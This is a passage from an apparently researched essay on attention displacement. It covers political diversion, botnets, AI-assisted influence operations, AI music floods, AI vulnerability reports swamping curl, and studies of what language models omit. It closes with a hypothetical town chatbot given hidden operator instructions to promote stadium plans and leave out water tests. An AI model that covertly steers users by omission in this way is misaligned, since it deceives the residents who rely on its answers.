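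The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with all 1,485 pairs of 55 common words from Trump's tweets. When they averaged the two outlets' coverage, 62 pairs became more frequent as coverage of the investigation rose and were followed by a drop in it. Of these pairs, 49 contained "job" or "jobs". Two pairs in the jobs group, "job" with "witch" and "job" with "hunt", fit the theory poorly. "Witch hunt" was Trump's name for the investigation, so some of these tweets probably didn't change the subject.

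Lewandowsky and colleagues also tested placebo topics that posed no threat to Trump. For skiing, football, gardening, vegetarian food and the economy, only 2 of 7,425 tests showed the full pattern, compared with 16 of 1,485 for the investigation in the *Times*. That contrast is fairly persuasive, though the Brexit test is less so. Brexit coverage had no statistically significant link with Trump's use of the three words, but the estimate, 0.028, was more than twice the *Times* estimate for the investigation and too imprecise for the researchers to show that the two differed.

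They called a hidden common cause the largest threat to their conclusions, and the day of the week could be one. The US government publishes its monthly jobs figures on Fridays, which gives a president a reason to tweet about jobs, and weekend news may cover an investigation less whatever he tweets. The controls for earlier coverage would capture part of this weekly pattern, but the models did not adjust directly for the day of the week.

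The second link, from tweets to coverage, is the weaker. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, in *Supplementary Material for Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, repeated the tests with other combinations of the three words. The apparent effect on coverage grew stronger without "immigration" but lost statistical significance without "China", and the estimates for "immigration" alone pointed slightly in the opposite direction. A model designed for counts, which in principle suits the data better, gave a *p*-value of 0.13 for the *Times*. They acknowledged that this link was less robust, that the associations might not be causal, and that they couldn't infer what Trump intended. Their blog post, *Trump's tweets and diversion of the media*, was less careful and said that his tweets depress harmful coverage.

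### Diversion or habit

Peterson (2025), in *Distracting from the Epstein files?*, tests deliberate diversion against the "always-on circus", the possibility that a politician who is provocative every day will sometimes be provocative on a bad news day by coincidence. In 2025 Trump faced pressure, including from his own party, to release government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Peterson used software to measure how novel each day's posts on Truth Social, Trump's own platform, were compared with those of the previous week. When mentions of Epstein on Fox News rose by one standard deviation, the novelty of Trump's posts rose by a total of 0.28 standard deviations over that day and the next three.

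Future mentions of Epstein didn't predict the novelty of Trump's posts, as they might have if the posts had caused the coverage, and mentions of college basketball had no clear effect. The links with coverage on CNN and MSNBC were weaker and not statistically significant, but Peterson did not test whether the difference from Fox was itself significant. The results are evidence against the idea that Trump creates the same level of spectacle every day. They don't show that he was changing the subject, because an unusually angry post about Epstein would also score as novel. Peterson also didn't examine whether coverage of the scandal fell after the posts.

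Journalists were more willing to name a motive. Michigan Public (2025) reported in July that the White House was trying to "distract and deflect", and described a night on which Trump attacked Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton and brought up the investigation of Russian interference. Lewandowsky and colleagues had assumed he wanted to avoid that subject. A list of threatening and diversionary topics fixed in advance can therefore be out of date a few years later.

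The Epstein story persisted, so if these were diversions, they did not end it. They may still have reduced its coverage.

Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) offers some support for the view that Trump posts out of habit. In the first four months of 2026, he posted 71 times about the 2020 election and 57 times about tariffs. If he returns to old grievances that often, a post about one of them during a scandal is poor evidence of a plan to divert attention.

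### Misdirection and smoke screens in Syria

Automated accounts can also flood a subject without help from journalists. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald, 2016) examines 130 Twitter accounts that posted about Syria during its civil war, for 35 weeks in 2012, until Twitter suspended them. Most were automated, and about half their activity was retweeting one another, though some of the 130 may have belonged to real people who joined in unwittingly.

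The researchers compared about 1,000 of the network's original tweets with a similar number by ordinary users writing in Arabic. Opinions made up 12% of the network's tweets, compared with 45% of the ordinary users'. About 53% of the network's tweets were conventional propaganda in the form of news, much of it from sites linked to the Syrian state news agency, and some of these tweets called the opposition terrorists. But another 32% had no clear connection with the war, compared with 3% of the ordinary users' tweets.

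Abokhodair and colleagues divide these unrelated tweets into two kinds. Misdirection uses a Syria hashtag to point readers to events elsewhere, such as Hurricane Sandy in the United States. Smoke screening hides the war behind other Syrian news, such as a jobs scheme for young people or a plan to produce 25 short films. Misdirection made up 59% of the unrelated tweets and smoke screening 41%. Smoke screening adds tweets about Syria while making the war harder to find, so anyone trying to detect displacement by counting mentions of the country would see attention to it rising.

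The network accounted for a far larger share of the posts in its channel than the 50-cent party did in its own. In the network's 28th week, the median of its 64 core accounts posted 5,733 times. At that rate, the core accounts would have produced about 50,000 tweets a day, while the researchers' collection of tweets about Syria grew by 150,000 to 500,000 a day. Yet few people retweeted the network's tweets. The network got 181 of them into the weekly lists of the 100 most retweeted, but users who appeared to be real had retweeted only 15 of those. The tweets these users shared most expressed opinions, such as one with a political cartoon.

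The low retweet counts probably mean the network failed at misdirection, which has to interest people, but flooding can work without interesting anyone. If someone searching for news of a massacre gives up after scrolling through 40 tweets about film subsidies, the flood has worked even if she retweeted none of them. Retweets don't measure this displacement, which depends on how many people missed reports they would otherwise have read. The researchers had no way to count those people. They also didn't identify who ran the network, and inferred its aims from what it posted.

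The evidence that people try to displace attention is much stronger than the evidence that they succeed. The disaster study showed that competing news can push an important story off the air, and the Zhanggong emails show officials ordering competing content during unrest. No study here both documented an intention to distract and measured how much attention the target lost as a result. Some attempts probably work, especially in a small channel or over a few hours, but the typical effect could be anywhere from negligible to large.

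The need for human labor also limited the older campaigns. King and colleagues looked extensively for signs of automation in the Zhanggong posts and concluded that people had written all of them, apparently while holding regular government jobs.

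## How generative AI changes the volume of competing content

A language model can write a day's worth of the Zhanggong employees' slogans in seconds, so producing a flood of them no longer takes hundreds of officials. Part of the third premise is that AI makes attention displacement easier or adds new routes to it. For content that people produce with AI, this depends on whether writing was the main obstacle.

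Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) made the case for concern in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions, whether its message is true or false. Such an operation may try to persuade people, mobilise those who already agree, or only distract the audience. Social media users' attention is already "spread thin", so a propagandist who fills it with alternative theories or irrelevant posts can keep people from considering an unwelcome story without convincing them of anything.

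Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the quality of each message probably matters far less for distraction than for persuasion. This seems right about the quality of the argument but not about how interesting the message is. A post can hold a reader's attention for a minute despite a bad argument, but not if it is dull, and they describe distracting material as "attention-grabbing".

### Cheap words and expensive audiences

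Existing propaganda campaigns were short of money and staff, their messages were unconvincing, and they were quickly detected. Goldstein and colleagues thought language models could partly overcome all of these problems. Models most clearly reduce the work of writing, but the variety they add may matter as much. Propagandists who wanted many messages used to copy and paste them, which made their campaigns easy to find and easy to ignore. A clerk who gets 4,000 copies of one letter can read it once and count the rest, but he has to open 4,000 differently worded letters to learn what is in them.

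Generative AI also makes translation easier. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, found that the typical pro-Russian account used two languages in 2024 and six by 2026, probably with help from AI. AI makes it easier to invent people and publications as well. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the research company Graphika, describes a Russian-linked operation called CopyCop that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating real media outlets and political organisations.

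Generative AI has not made it easier to gain an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following, who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the tweet from an account with 827 followers got 57. Both took the same effort to write, yet one got more than 2,600 times as many views as the other. Six tweets are too few to separate the effect of follower count from that of other differences between the accounts.

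Winning readers' trust is also hard to automate. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a fake research centre that Russian operatives used to try to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT, but they also recruited local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published appeared to be these recruits' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

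How much AI saves a sender therefore depends on how much of their money and time goes to writing rather than delivery. Suppose a propagandist spends $2 on writing each post and $8 on building accounts that people follow and platforms don't remove. If AI makes the writing free, he saves 20%. A resident with an opinion about a stadium might spend an hour writing a letter and almost no time or money sending it, so a writing tool saves nearly all the effort. In Anderson and de Palma's terms, γ, the cost of a message, falls a little for the propagandist and almost to zero for the resident.

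### Campaigns that few people saw

The most explicit recent evidence of planned distraction comes from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The reports listed more than 100 tactics, including flooding critical conversations with favourable or irrelevant posts. According to the reports, 300 people worked on such operations in one province. One unit recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

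Shares are a poor measure of flooding, as the Syrian accounts suggested, but views, which are a better measure, were also low where OpenAI could find them. In October 2025 the same user asked for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included stirring up anger about American tariffs to distract people from relations with China. The model refused, but a later status report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without it. Investigators found cartoons about tariffs and videos attacking Takaichi. No video on the YouTube channel they examined had more than four views, and the most-viewed cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108.

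The operators said that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days, so investigators probably saw only part of the campaign. AI's contribution is also uncertain. The posts the investigators found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, though one Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The user also wrote that provincial teams had experimented with Chinese models.

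Impersonating a critic may have worked better. The user claimed that operators had created dozens of accounts resembling that of Hui Bo, a critic on X, so that people searching for him would find the copies. When OpenAI's investigators searched for his name, the top results included several copies but not the real account. Because a results page has few top places, a copy can displace the original there even if it has no followers. But X had also restricted Hui's real account, which may explain its absence, and none of this required AI.

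Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found the same general pattern in a wider set of operations. AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the material was mostly crude and, judging by engagement figures, reached few real people. They called earlier expectations of sophisticated AI campaigns "largely overstated". In a 2025 talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro similarly found little evidence that influence campaigns had major effects or that language models were amplifying propaganda.

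There are exceptions. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and disparaged the United States, used AI voices to narrate more than 4,500 videos and collected 120 million views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount that figure because the videos failed to win organic engagement, but a view counts toward attention displacement even if the viewer never clicks "like". If most of those views came from people, Shadow Play took up a great deal of viewing time. Its purpose, however, was to promote China, and nobody knows what the viewers would have watched instead. The French government's agency for detecting foreign interference also concluded that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, despite minimal engagement with its posts.

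Two Six Technologies found that the accounts it tracked on X halved their volume of posts between 2024 and 2026. The typical account received one like, share or reply for every 3 to 50 posts, but about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year received 17 to 22 per post, and each of these had tens of thousands of followers. The decline in posts doesn't contradict the growth that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe, since they also looked at websites and video channels and had chosen operations known to use AI.

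The method would also miss some of the accounts that matter most here, because it looked for long-lived accounts that at least sometimes posted openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material. It would exclude an account that posted only recipes and football under a protest hashtag, or a disposable account that promoted a single story.

### Accounts that coordinate with one another

Groups of AI accounts with few followers might follow and reply to one another so that a platform's ranking system treats their posts as popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* gives this as one reason for concern. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, include claims that it uses AI to profile people and write individual messages for them in large campaigns. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in operation.

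Two Six Technologies also found that the operators it studied were not widely using AI agents to create accounts. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout the three years, and operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. The contractor suggests that the operators may lack the skill to deploy agents, or that X may be good at blocking them. If the obstacle is skill, better agents could remove it quickly.

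Automated accounts have had more success outside politics, or at least outside known influence operations. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite a warning from the non-profit AI Forensics that 25% of top search results on TikTok contained AI-generated imagery, and that "agentic AI accounts" had posted over 80% of this material. The share presumably varies with what people search for, but each of those results takes a place that another video would have had, which most of the political campaigns did not achieve.

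On social media, AI has clearly made attention displacement easier to attempt, but there is little evidence that covert political campaigns have used it to displace much attention.

### Half the uploads and few of the listeners

Music streaming gives an unusually clear comparison of supply with attention, because one company counts both. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that in October the French streaming service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams they did receive were fraudulent, which usually means that someone had a program play the tracks to collect royalties. If that fraud rate still holds, the share of all streams in which a person chose to hear an AI track, or at least didn't skip it, is about

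(1% to 3%) × 15% = 0.15% to 0.45%.

Music streamed by bots doesn't take up anyone's attention. The streams could take money from musicians, but Deezer excludes the fraudulent ones it detects from royalty payments.

The supply of AI-generated music has also grown without an obvious increase in listening. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported almost 75,000 AI-generated uploads a day in April, and again put their share of streams at 1% to 3%. That range is too wide to prove that listening stayed flat, because the share could have tripled from 1% to 3% within it.

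The gap between uploads and streams exaggerates how badly AI music does in open competition. A new track competes with decades of recorded music as well as other new uploads, and most new songs by human beginners probably get few listeners too. More importantly, Deezer removes every track it identifies as AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share of streams to this policy. Deezer has an interest in saying so because it sells its detection software, but the explanation is plausible.

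People who came from other services had encountered more AI music. Deezer (2026) checked the playlists of over 53,000 people who joined in October and found that nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track. This suggests that the 1% to 3% figure reflects Deezer's filter as well as its customers' tastes. It doesn't show that AI music had displaced much other music, because one track in a collection of thousands takes up little listening time.

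Deezer's software looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. A social media company would find that filter harder to copy, because a two-sentence post probably contains much less to detect. A platform can still rank a post low because nobody reads it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Institutions that have to read what arrives

A software project can't treat incoming reports the way Deezer treats music, because any report it drops might describe a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. In *The pressure* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. A small group of maintainers assesses every report of a possible vulnerability.

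In 2025 many of the reports were AI-written nonsense, describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The project had been paying people who found real flaws, but it ended those payments on 1 February 2026, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *High-Quality Chaos*. By spring the nonsense had almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept growing. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Stenberg's May count of more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that about ten reports had been arriving each day and that he had spent most of the week on them.

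In the months before he wrote *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) received hundreds of reports, all of which involved AI to some extent. Many people who object to AI tell him to ignore the "slop", but he replies that the reports are typically accurate, though far too long.

Accurate reports can create a lot of work for the people who receive them. In late October, curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for vulnerabilities, and on 5 November the service sent the maintainers 45 findings in a single email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

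Companies that scan their own software face the same imbalance. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of one business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, a first look at all of them would take 1,780 hours, and the company put the labour cost at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and Contrast Security has reason to choose a striking case because it sells rival tools. But Stenberg estimates that a curl report takes longer, from several hours to several days.

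Extra content displaces other content more directly in a queue like this than in a ranked feed. Suppose a platform shows a reader the 100 posts most likely to interest her out of 10,000. If a campaign adds 5,000 posts that nobody wants to read, they rank below the first 100 and she still sees the same posts, so *D* is zero. But if a team receives ten reports a day and can finish only four, the backlog grows by six a day, and after ten days a new report has 60 ahead of it and waits 15 days. Even unimportant reports add to the wait, because the maintainers can't tell which ones are unimportant until they have done much of the work.

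curl's maintainers can't simply refuse the minor reports either. The software industry keeps a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and if curl declines to list a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else may list it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, therefore announced a different remedy. From 26 October, researchers had to report flaws of low or medium severity on a public website, and only the more serious ones would go to the private queue. Over 90% of earlier submissions had fallen below that line, so if reporters sort their findings correctly, ten private reports a day become about one.

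The change reduces the chance that a dangerous flaw waits behind trivial ones, and it lets volunteers help with the rest. But attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before a fix reaches users. The number of reports therefore puts curl's users at slightly more risk, even if the maintainers never overlook a serious one.

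It is unknown whether the maintainers have overlooked a dangerous vulnerability because of the flood of reports. Stenberg doesn't describe one, and part of the extra reading time came from longer working days rather than from other reports. He wrote in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about it. Unlike the stadium letters, most of the reports also help the people who have to read them. Fixing 41 real problems makes curl better, but that benefit has to be weighed against what the maintainers would otherwise have done with the time.

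Stenberg's slides name 27 other overloaded projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. The problem has also reached at least one author. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a report that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting corrections to his books because readers with language models could generate them faster than he could check them.

Other institutions are probably vulnerable to the extent that their rules prevent them from skipping submissions. A judge has to rule on a motion even if AI drafted it. A journal editor can reject a manuscript after one page, but fluent prose makes an empty paper harder to recognise that quickly. American agencies that consult the public have to respond to significant comments, so they can't simply count the comments for and against. A legislator's office can count letters, which helps it handle a large number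 about one bill but makes it more likely to miss a letter about something else. These predictions are based on how each institution works, and confirming them would require counts of AI-written submissions and measurements of the delays they cause.

Two of the defences that Goldstein and colleagues discussed would not have helped curl much. They suggested that bodies which rely on public input reduce their exposure to misleading AI content, but most of curl's reports are accurate. They also discussed having platforms require proof that a person is behind each account, but real people are already behind many of curl's reports, just as real residents sent the stadium letters.

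The maintainers could instead have a model read the reports first. Anthropic's scanner had in effect done this for its own findings, rating one as a medium-severity vulnerability and 44 as low-severity. The maintainers, who had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, disagreed with 41 of the 45 ratings. All 41 were too high, so someone who relied on them would have wasted time rather than missed a danger.

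## How AI assistants choose what users notice

The scanner's inflated ratings wasted the time of curl's maintainers. An assistant that leaves something out can do its user more harm, because a short, accurate answer gives no sign of what is missing. A councillor who asks a chatbot for a paragraph on the town's problems might get four or five. If lead isn't among them, she has no reason to ask about it, even though nobody has tried to distract her or flooded her with information.

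The omission can happen at several stages. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) describes an assistant that answers questions about the news by searching the web, ranking the sources it retrieves and writing an answer from some of them. A report about lead could be left out because the search missed it, because it ranked twentieth, or because the answer had room for only four items, and the user would see the same answer in each case.

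### Arguments that short answers leave out

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) measures what eight language models include and emphasise when they answer contested questions. The models answered 28 questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment or ban homeschooling, with a limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or no limit. Each model answered every question five times under each of these six length conditions, which produced 6,720 responses, including 75 refusals that were excluded.

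The study compared the responses with an existing list of 243 "key points", a professional debater's summaries of the main arguments for and against each proposal. Another language model judged whether each response asserted a point, mentioned it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Two people also labelled 200 of these cases, and the judge agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

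Coverage is the share of the listed points that a model's responses assert. The list has ten points on capital punishment, five for abolition and five against. Suppose a model answers the question five times in 100 words. All five answers assert that state killing is wrong and that an execution is irreversible. Four assert that the death penalty doesn't deter crime, three that it is acceptable for severe crimes, and one that it helps victims' families. None of them asserts any of the other five points. Coverage is then

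(5 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1) / (10 × 5) = 18/50 = 36%.

If two of the answers also mention the claim that executions prevent crime, but only to rebut it, coverage stays at 36%.

Priority measures which points a model keeps when its response must be short. A point is "core" for a model if, at every word limit from 50 to 200, at least three of its five responses include it. Elaboration is the share of a response's words devoted to each point.

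Responses of up to 100 words covered 25% to 33% of the points, depending on the model. Responses of 300 to 500 words covered 42% to 50%, and six of the eight models wrote about that much when they had no limit. At the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 8.7 percentage points more than Grok 4, but it wrote about three times as many words. Most of the gap disappeared among responses of similar length. How much a response leaves out therefore depends more on its length than on which of these models wrote it.

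For each model, 13% to 22% of the points were core, and 26% to 35% never appeared as claims in any of its 20 responses to a question at the four shortest limits. To see which side the omissions favoured, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan assigned the arguments to a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, and an economic axis, from left to right. They calculated a "tilt" for each measure, counting libertarian or left-wing points as positive and authoritarian or right-wing points as negative. In the capital punishment example, abolition gets 14 of the 18 assertions, so if abolition is the libertarian side, the coverage tilt is 14/50 − 4/50 = +0.20.

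The list contains slightly more libertarian and left-wing points than opposing ones, so a model that treated every point alike would also have a small positive tilt. The table gives this baseline and the eight models' average tilt, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Measure | Social tilt (libertarian is positive) | Economic tilt (left is positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the list | +0.04 | +0.06 |
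| Priority | +0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) | +0.18 (0.09 to 0.24) |
| Elaboration | +0.23 (0.15 to 0.32) | +0.31 (0.16 to 0.44) |

Coverage tilted the same way, although Grok 4 fell slightly below the economic baseline. The first argument usually favoured the same side too, and was libertarian in 62.5% of responses on social questions and left-wing in 57.3% on economic ones.

The direction of the social tilt is fairly certain. The economic result is based on only nine of the 28 questions, and Grok 4 was close enough to the baseline that chance could explain the difference. All the questions were in English. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan warn against treating the tilts as absolute measures of bias, since they depend on the list and on how each measure weights a point.

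A model's tilt toward some arguments is not necessarily a fault. The list of arguments includes both the claim that the death penalty prevents crime and the claim that it is an ineffective deterrent. At most one of these can be right, and a model that gave them equal space would mislead readers. The researchers measured emphasis without judging whether the arguments were sound.

The study's main limitation for attention displacement is that it covers only arguments within an issue, and someone who asks whether to abolish capital punishment is already thinking about that issue. The study also measures only text, so it doesn't show what readers noticed or remembered, let alone which issues they came to consider important. Nor is a list of ten arguments a good estimate of *A*₀, because a reader who gets four of them from a chatbot might have found only two in a newspaper. The chatbot would then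 have increased her attention to the arguments even though it left six out.

### Solutions that training makes rarer

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then teach it to follow instructions and give useful answers, a stage called post-training. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined how post-training changes the solutions models suggest for climate change. They put 64 versions of a request such as "In a sentence, describe the best concrete solution to resolve the climate crisis" to base and post-trained models from eight open families. They collected 50 answers to each version and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

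Post-training made renewable energy much more common in the models' answers, while social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. One base model's answer was a "social and environmental transformation" that started from economic justice, while the post-trained version's answer was renewable energy with carbon capture. Nuclear power also became rarer after post-training, but it and carbon pricing appeared more often in answers from leading commercial models than in those from the smaller post-trained models. A solution rarely mentioned by one generation of models can therefore become more common in the next.

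Peter and colleagues report that the odds of renewable energy appearing in an answer were about 44.7 times as high for large post-trained models as for smaller base models. Odds can rise much faster than probabilities. For example, if a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 44.7 gives about 11.2, or a probability of 11.2/12.2 ≈ 92%, so renewable energy would appear about 4.6 times as often. The comparison also combines the effects of post-training and model size.

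The study found a similar pattern for poverty and homelessness. Responses from post-trained models favoured universal basic income and retraining workers, and seldom included reforms aimed at landlords or pensions. These reforms are still topics within an issue, but omitting them is closer to displacement than omitting arguments about capital punishment, because a policy that nobody suggests may never reach a council's agenda.

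Some of this narrowing is appropriate when a user asks for the "best" solution. A base model that names 15 different solutions in 50 attempts answers that question poorly. An individual user might not notice the narrowing, because someone who asks once gets one sentence from either the base model or the assistant. The loss appears across thousands of users, when nearly all of them read about solar panels.

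Peter and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling commercial models to brainstorm before answering made their suggestions more varied, but the neglected political and economic topics stayed rare and clean transport became rarer. The second remedy was to use ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, and its suggestions stayed closest to the range of the base models. They conclude that several specialised models would preserve more perspectives than a few general ones, but one specialised model on one subject is limited evidence for that.

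### Issues that assistants name

Some people ask an assistant directly which issues matter. In the week before the 2024 US presidential election, *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) put questions such as "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?" to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It sorted the issues in the answers by how much each party's voters cared about them, according to surveys, and did the same for the results of four search engines.

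Google's results were the most lopsided. Of the issues they mentioned, 83% mattered more to Republicans, or 62% when the economy is excluded. The chatbots were more balanced, but they still mentioned issues that mattered much more to Republicans almost twice as often as issues that mattered much more to Democrats. The American part of the audit included only 77 chatbot answers, and newer models may behave differently.

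ChatGPT's emphasis on each issue was fairly close to the importance voters gave it in surveys, but less close to the amount of news coverage it received. Whether ChatGPT displaced an issue therefore depends on whether we compare its emphasis with voters' priorities or journalists'. An assistant that matches the surveys by listing what people already worry about will leave out a danger they haven't heard of, such as the lead in the nurse's letter, even though matching the surveys looks neutral.

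Geiß, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared chatbots with search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. For ordinary queries, all three emphasised very similar issues and candidates. The main difference was that chatbots gave the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news concentrated on the largest. If chatbot users would otherwise have read the news or used a search engine, the chatbots probably displaced little attention from any issue, though they shifted some from large parties to smaller ones.

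The answers changed considerably when a query included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, because the chatbots emphasised different issues and parties to suit the query. A small survey of voters suggested that few gave chatbots such information, or used them for the election at all, so Geiß concluded that the current impact was low. That could change quickly, because an assistant that stores earlier conversations may have access to a user's job and politics even when the query doesn't mention them.

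### From an answer to a sense of importance

While these studies examined what systems show users, *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments* (Bryanov, 2023) tested the effect of leaving a subject out, using a news feed instead of a chatbot. Bryanov showed 785 Americans three screenshots that imitated Google News, each with eight real headlines. Six of the 24 headlines were about abortion for some participants and about drugs for the others, and neither group saw anything about the other subject. Participants could not open the articles. Bryanov then asked them to list the most important problems facing the nation.

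About 10.8% of participants named the issue their feed had emphasised, and 4.6% named the one it had left out. So a few headlines affected what some people considered important, at least for a few minutes. But no participant saw a feed with ordinary coverage of both issues. The gap of 6.2 percentage points could therefore come from emphasising one issue, leaving out the other, or both, and only the effect of leaving one out would be evidence of displacement.

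In a second test, participants saw technology news about both AI regulation and cybersecurity, with one subject always in the top half of the feed and the other in the bottom half. The order made almost no difference overall. About 32% named the subject at the top and 31% the one at the bottom. Bryanov suspects that participants didn't realise the order meant anything. The contrast with the first test is still relevant to assistants, because a subject that doesn't fit in a short answer is left out completely, as drugs or abortion was in that test.

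In both tests, emphasis had a larger effect when the feed was labelled "top stories" than when the label suggested that other users had chosen the headlines. In the first test, the effect was largest among people who saw the "top stories" label and trusted journalists to choose news by its importance. A chatbot's list of five major issues might carry similar authority with people who trust the chatbot, but Bryanov's experiment doesn't show whether it does.

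For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Resendez, Araujo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands who got their news mainly from Google Assistant, Facebook or the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Every day for a week in October 2021, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers counted how often each person's answers appeared among the most common answers, both in the whole sample and among users of the same channel.

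The researchers had expected NOS readers to agree most and Facebook users least, with Google Assistant users in between. The results did not support this prediction or the ones about trust and attention. NOS readers and Facebook users did not differ significantly from each other, and Google Assistant users tended to agree least, possibly because the assistant tailored its news to each user's location and language. But the participants had chosen their own channels, and people who get their news from a smart speaker may already have had unusual priorities. The researchers also didn't compare the answers with what the assistant had played, so its users may just have heard or remembered less news. In addition, a voice assistant that played news clips in 2021 worked quite differently from a chatbot that writes its own summary.

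Assistants can also direct people's attention as they write. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) reported that AI suggestions drew them away from developing their own ideas and towards judging the text on the screen. One disagreed with a suggestion but still wrote about its topic, because it "made me want to push back at it". The suggestion determined the subject without persuading the writer. In the clerk's town, a writing tool that suggested a sentence about jobs to every resident could lead even the stadium's opponents to write about jobs, leaving less room in their letters for traffic.

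No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or another source of news and then measured which issues they considered important. The nearest evidence is about knowledge. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as those who used a search engine. This is reassuring about the quality of the answers, but the participants already had an issue to look up, so the result doesn't show whether chatbots affect which issues people consider important.

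### One agenda or many

Critics worry both that assistants will lead everyone to the same few subjects and that they will leave people without a shared agenda. Today's models provide more direct evidence for the first worry. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard selection. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found less variety in the claims that language models made than in web search results. Both findings suggest that people who ask similar questions will get answers with similar omissions, though neither shows that the models narrow the range of public issues.

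The evidence for fragmentation comes mainly from the personalised queries in Norway, with weaker support from the Dutch survey. Fragmentation and uniformity can occur together, because the same chatbot can give thousands of people the same list and give a different one to anyone who mentions being a farmer.

Suppose 10,000 residents ask an assistant about local problems, and it names five of the town's 20 problems in each answer. If everyone gets the same list, all 10,000 residents read about those five problems and nobody reads about the other 15. If the assistant chooses five at random for each person, about 2,500 residents read about each problem. The residents read 50,000 mentions in total either way.

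Identical lists do more harm when the danger is hidden, like the lead. If lead is the sixth problem, nobody reads about it, whereas with varied lists 2,500 people could read about it and tell their neighbours. Varied lists may do more harm when the problem is already well known, because a campaign that needs 5,000 signatures could struggle to find enough people who have read about it. Real personalisation isn't random, so it might show the lead to nurses, who would recognise the danger, but not to the councillors who have to vote on the pipes.

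At present, an assistant's omissions are a risk mainly where many people ask similar questions and check few other sources. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political content appears regularly in conversations with AI, but only in a minority of them. According to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, up to 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote in 2024, though most of them presumably also saw the news.

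### Hidden instructions

An AI assistant can omit a subject without anyone intending it to, but someone could also cause the omission deliberately. A developer can train a model to avoid a subject, and an operator (an organization that builds a service on the model) can add instructions that users don't see. For example, a town that offered residents a chatbot could instruct it to recommend the stadium plans and leave out the water tests.

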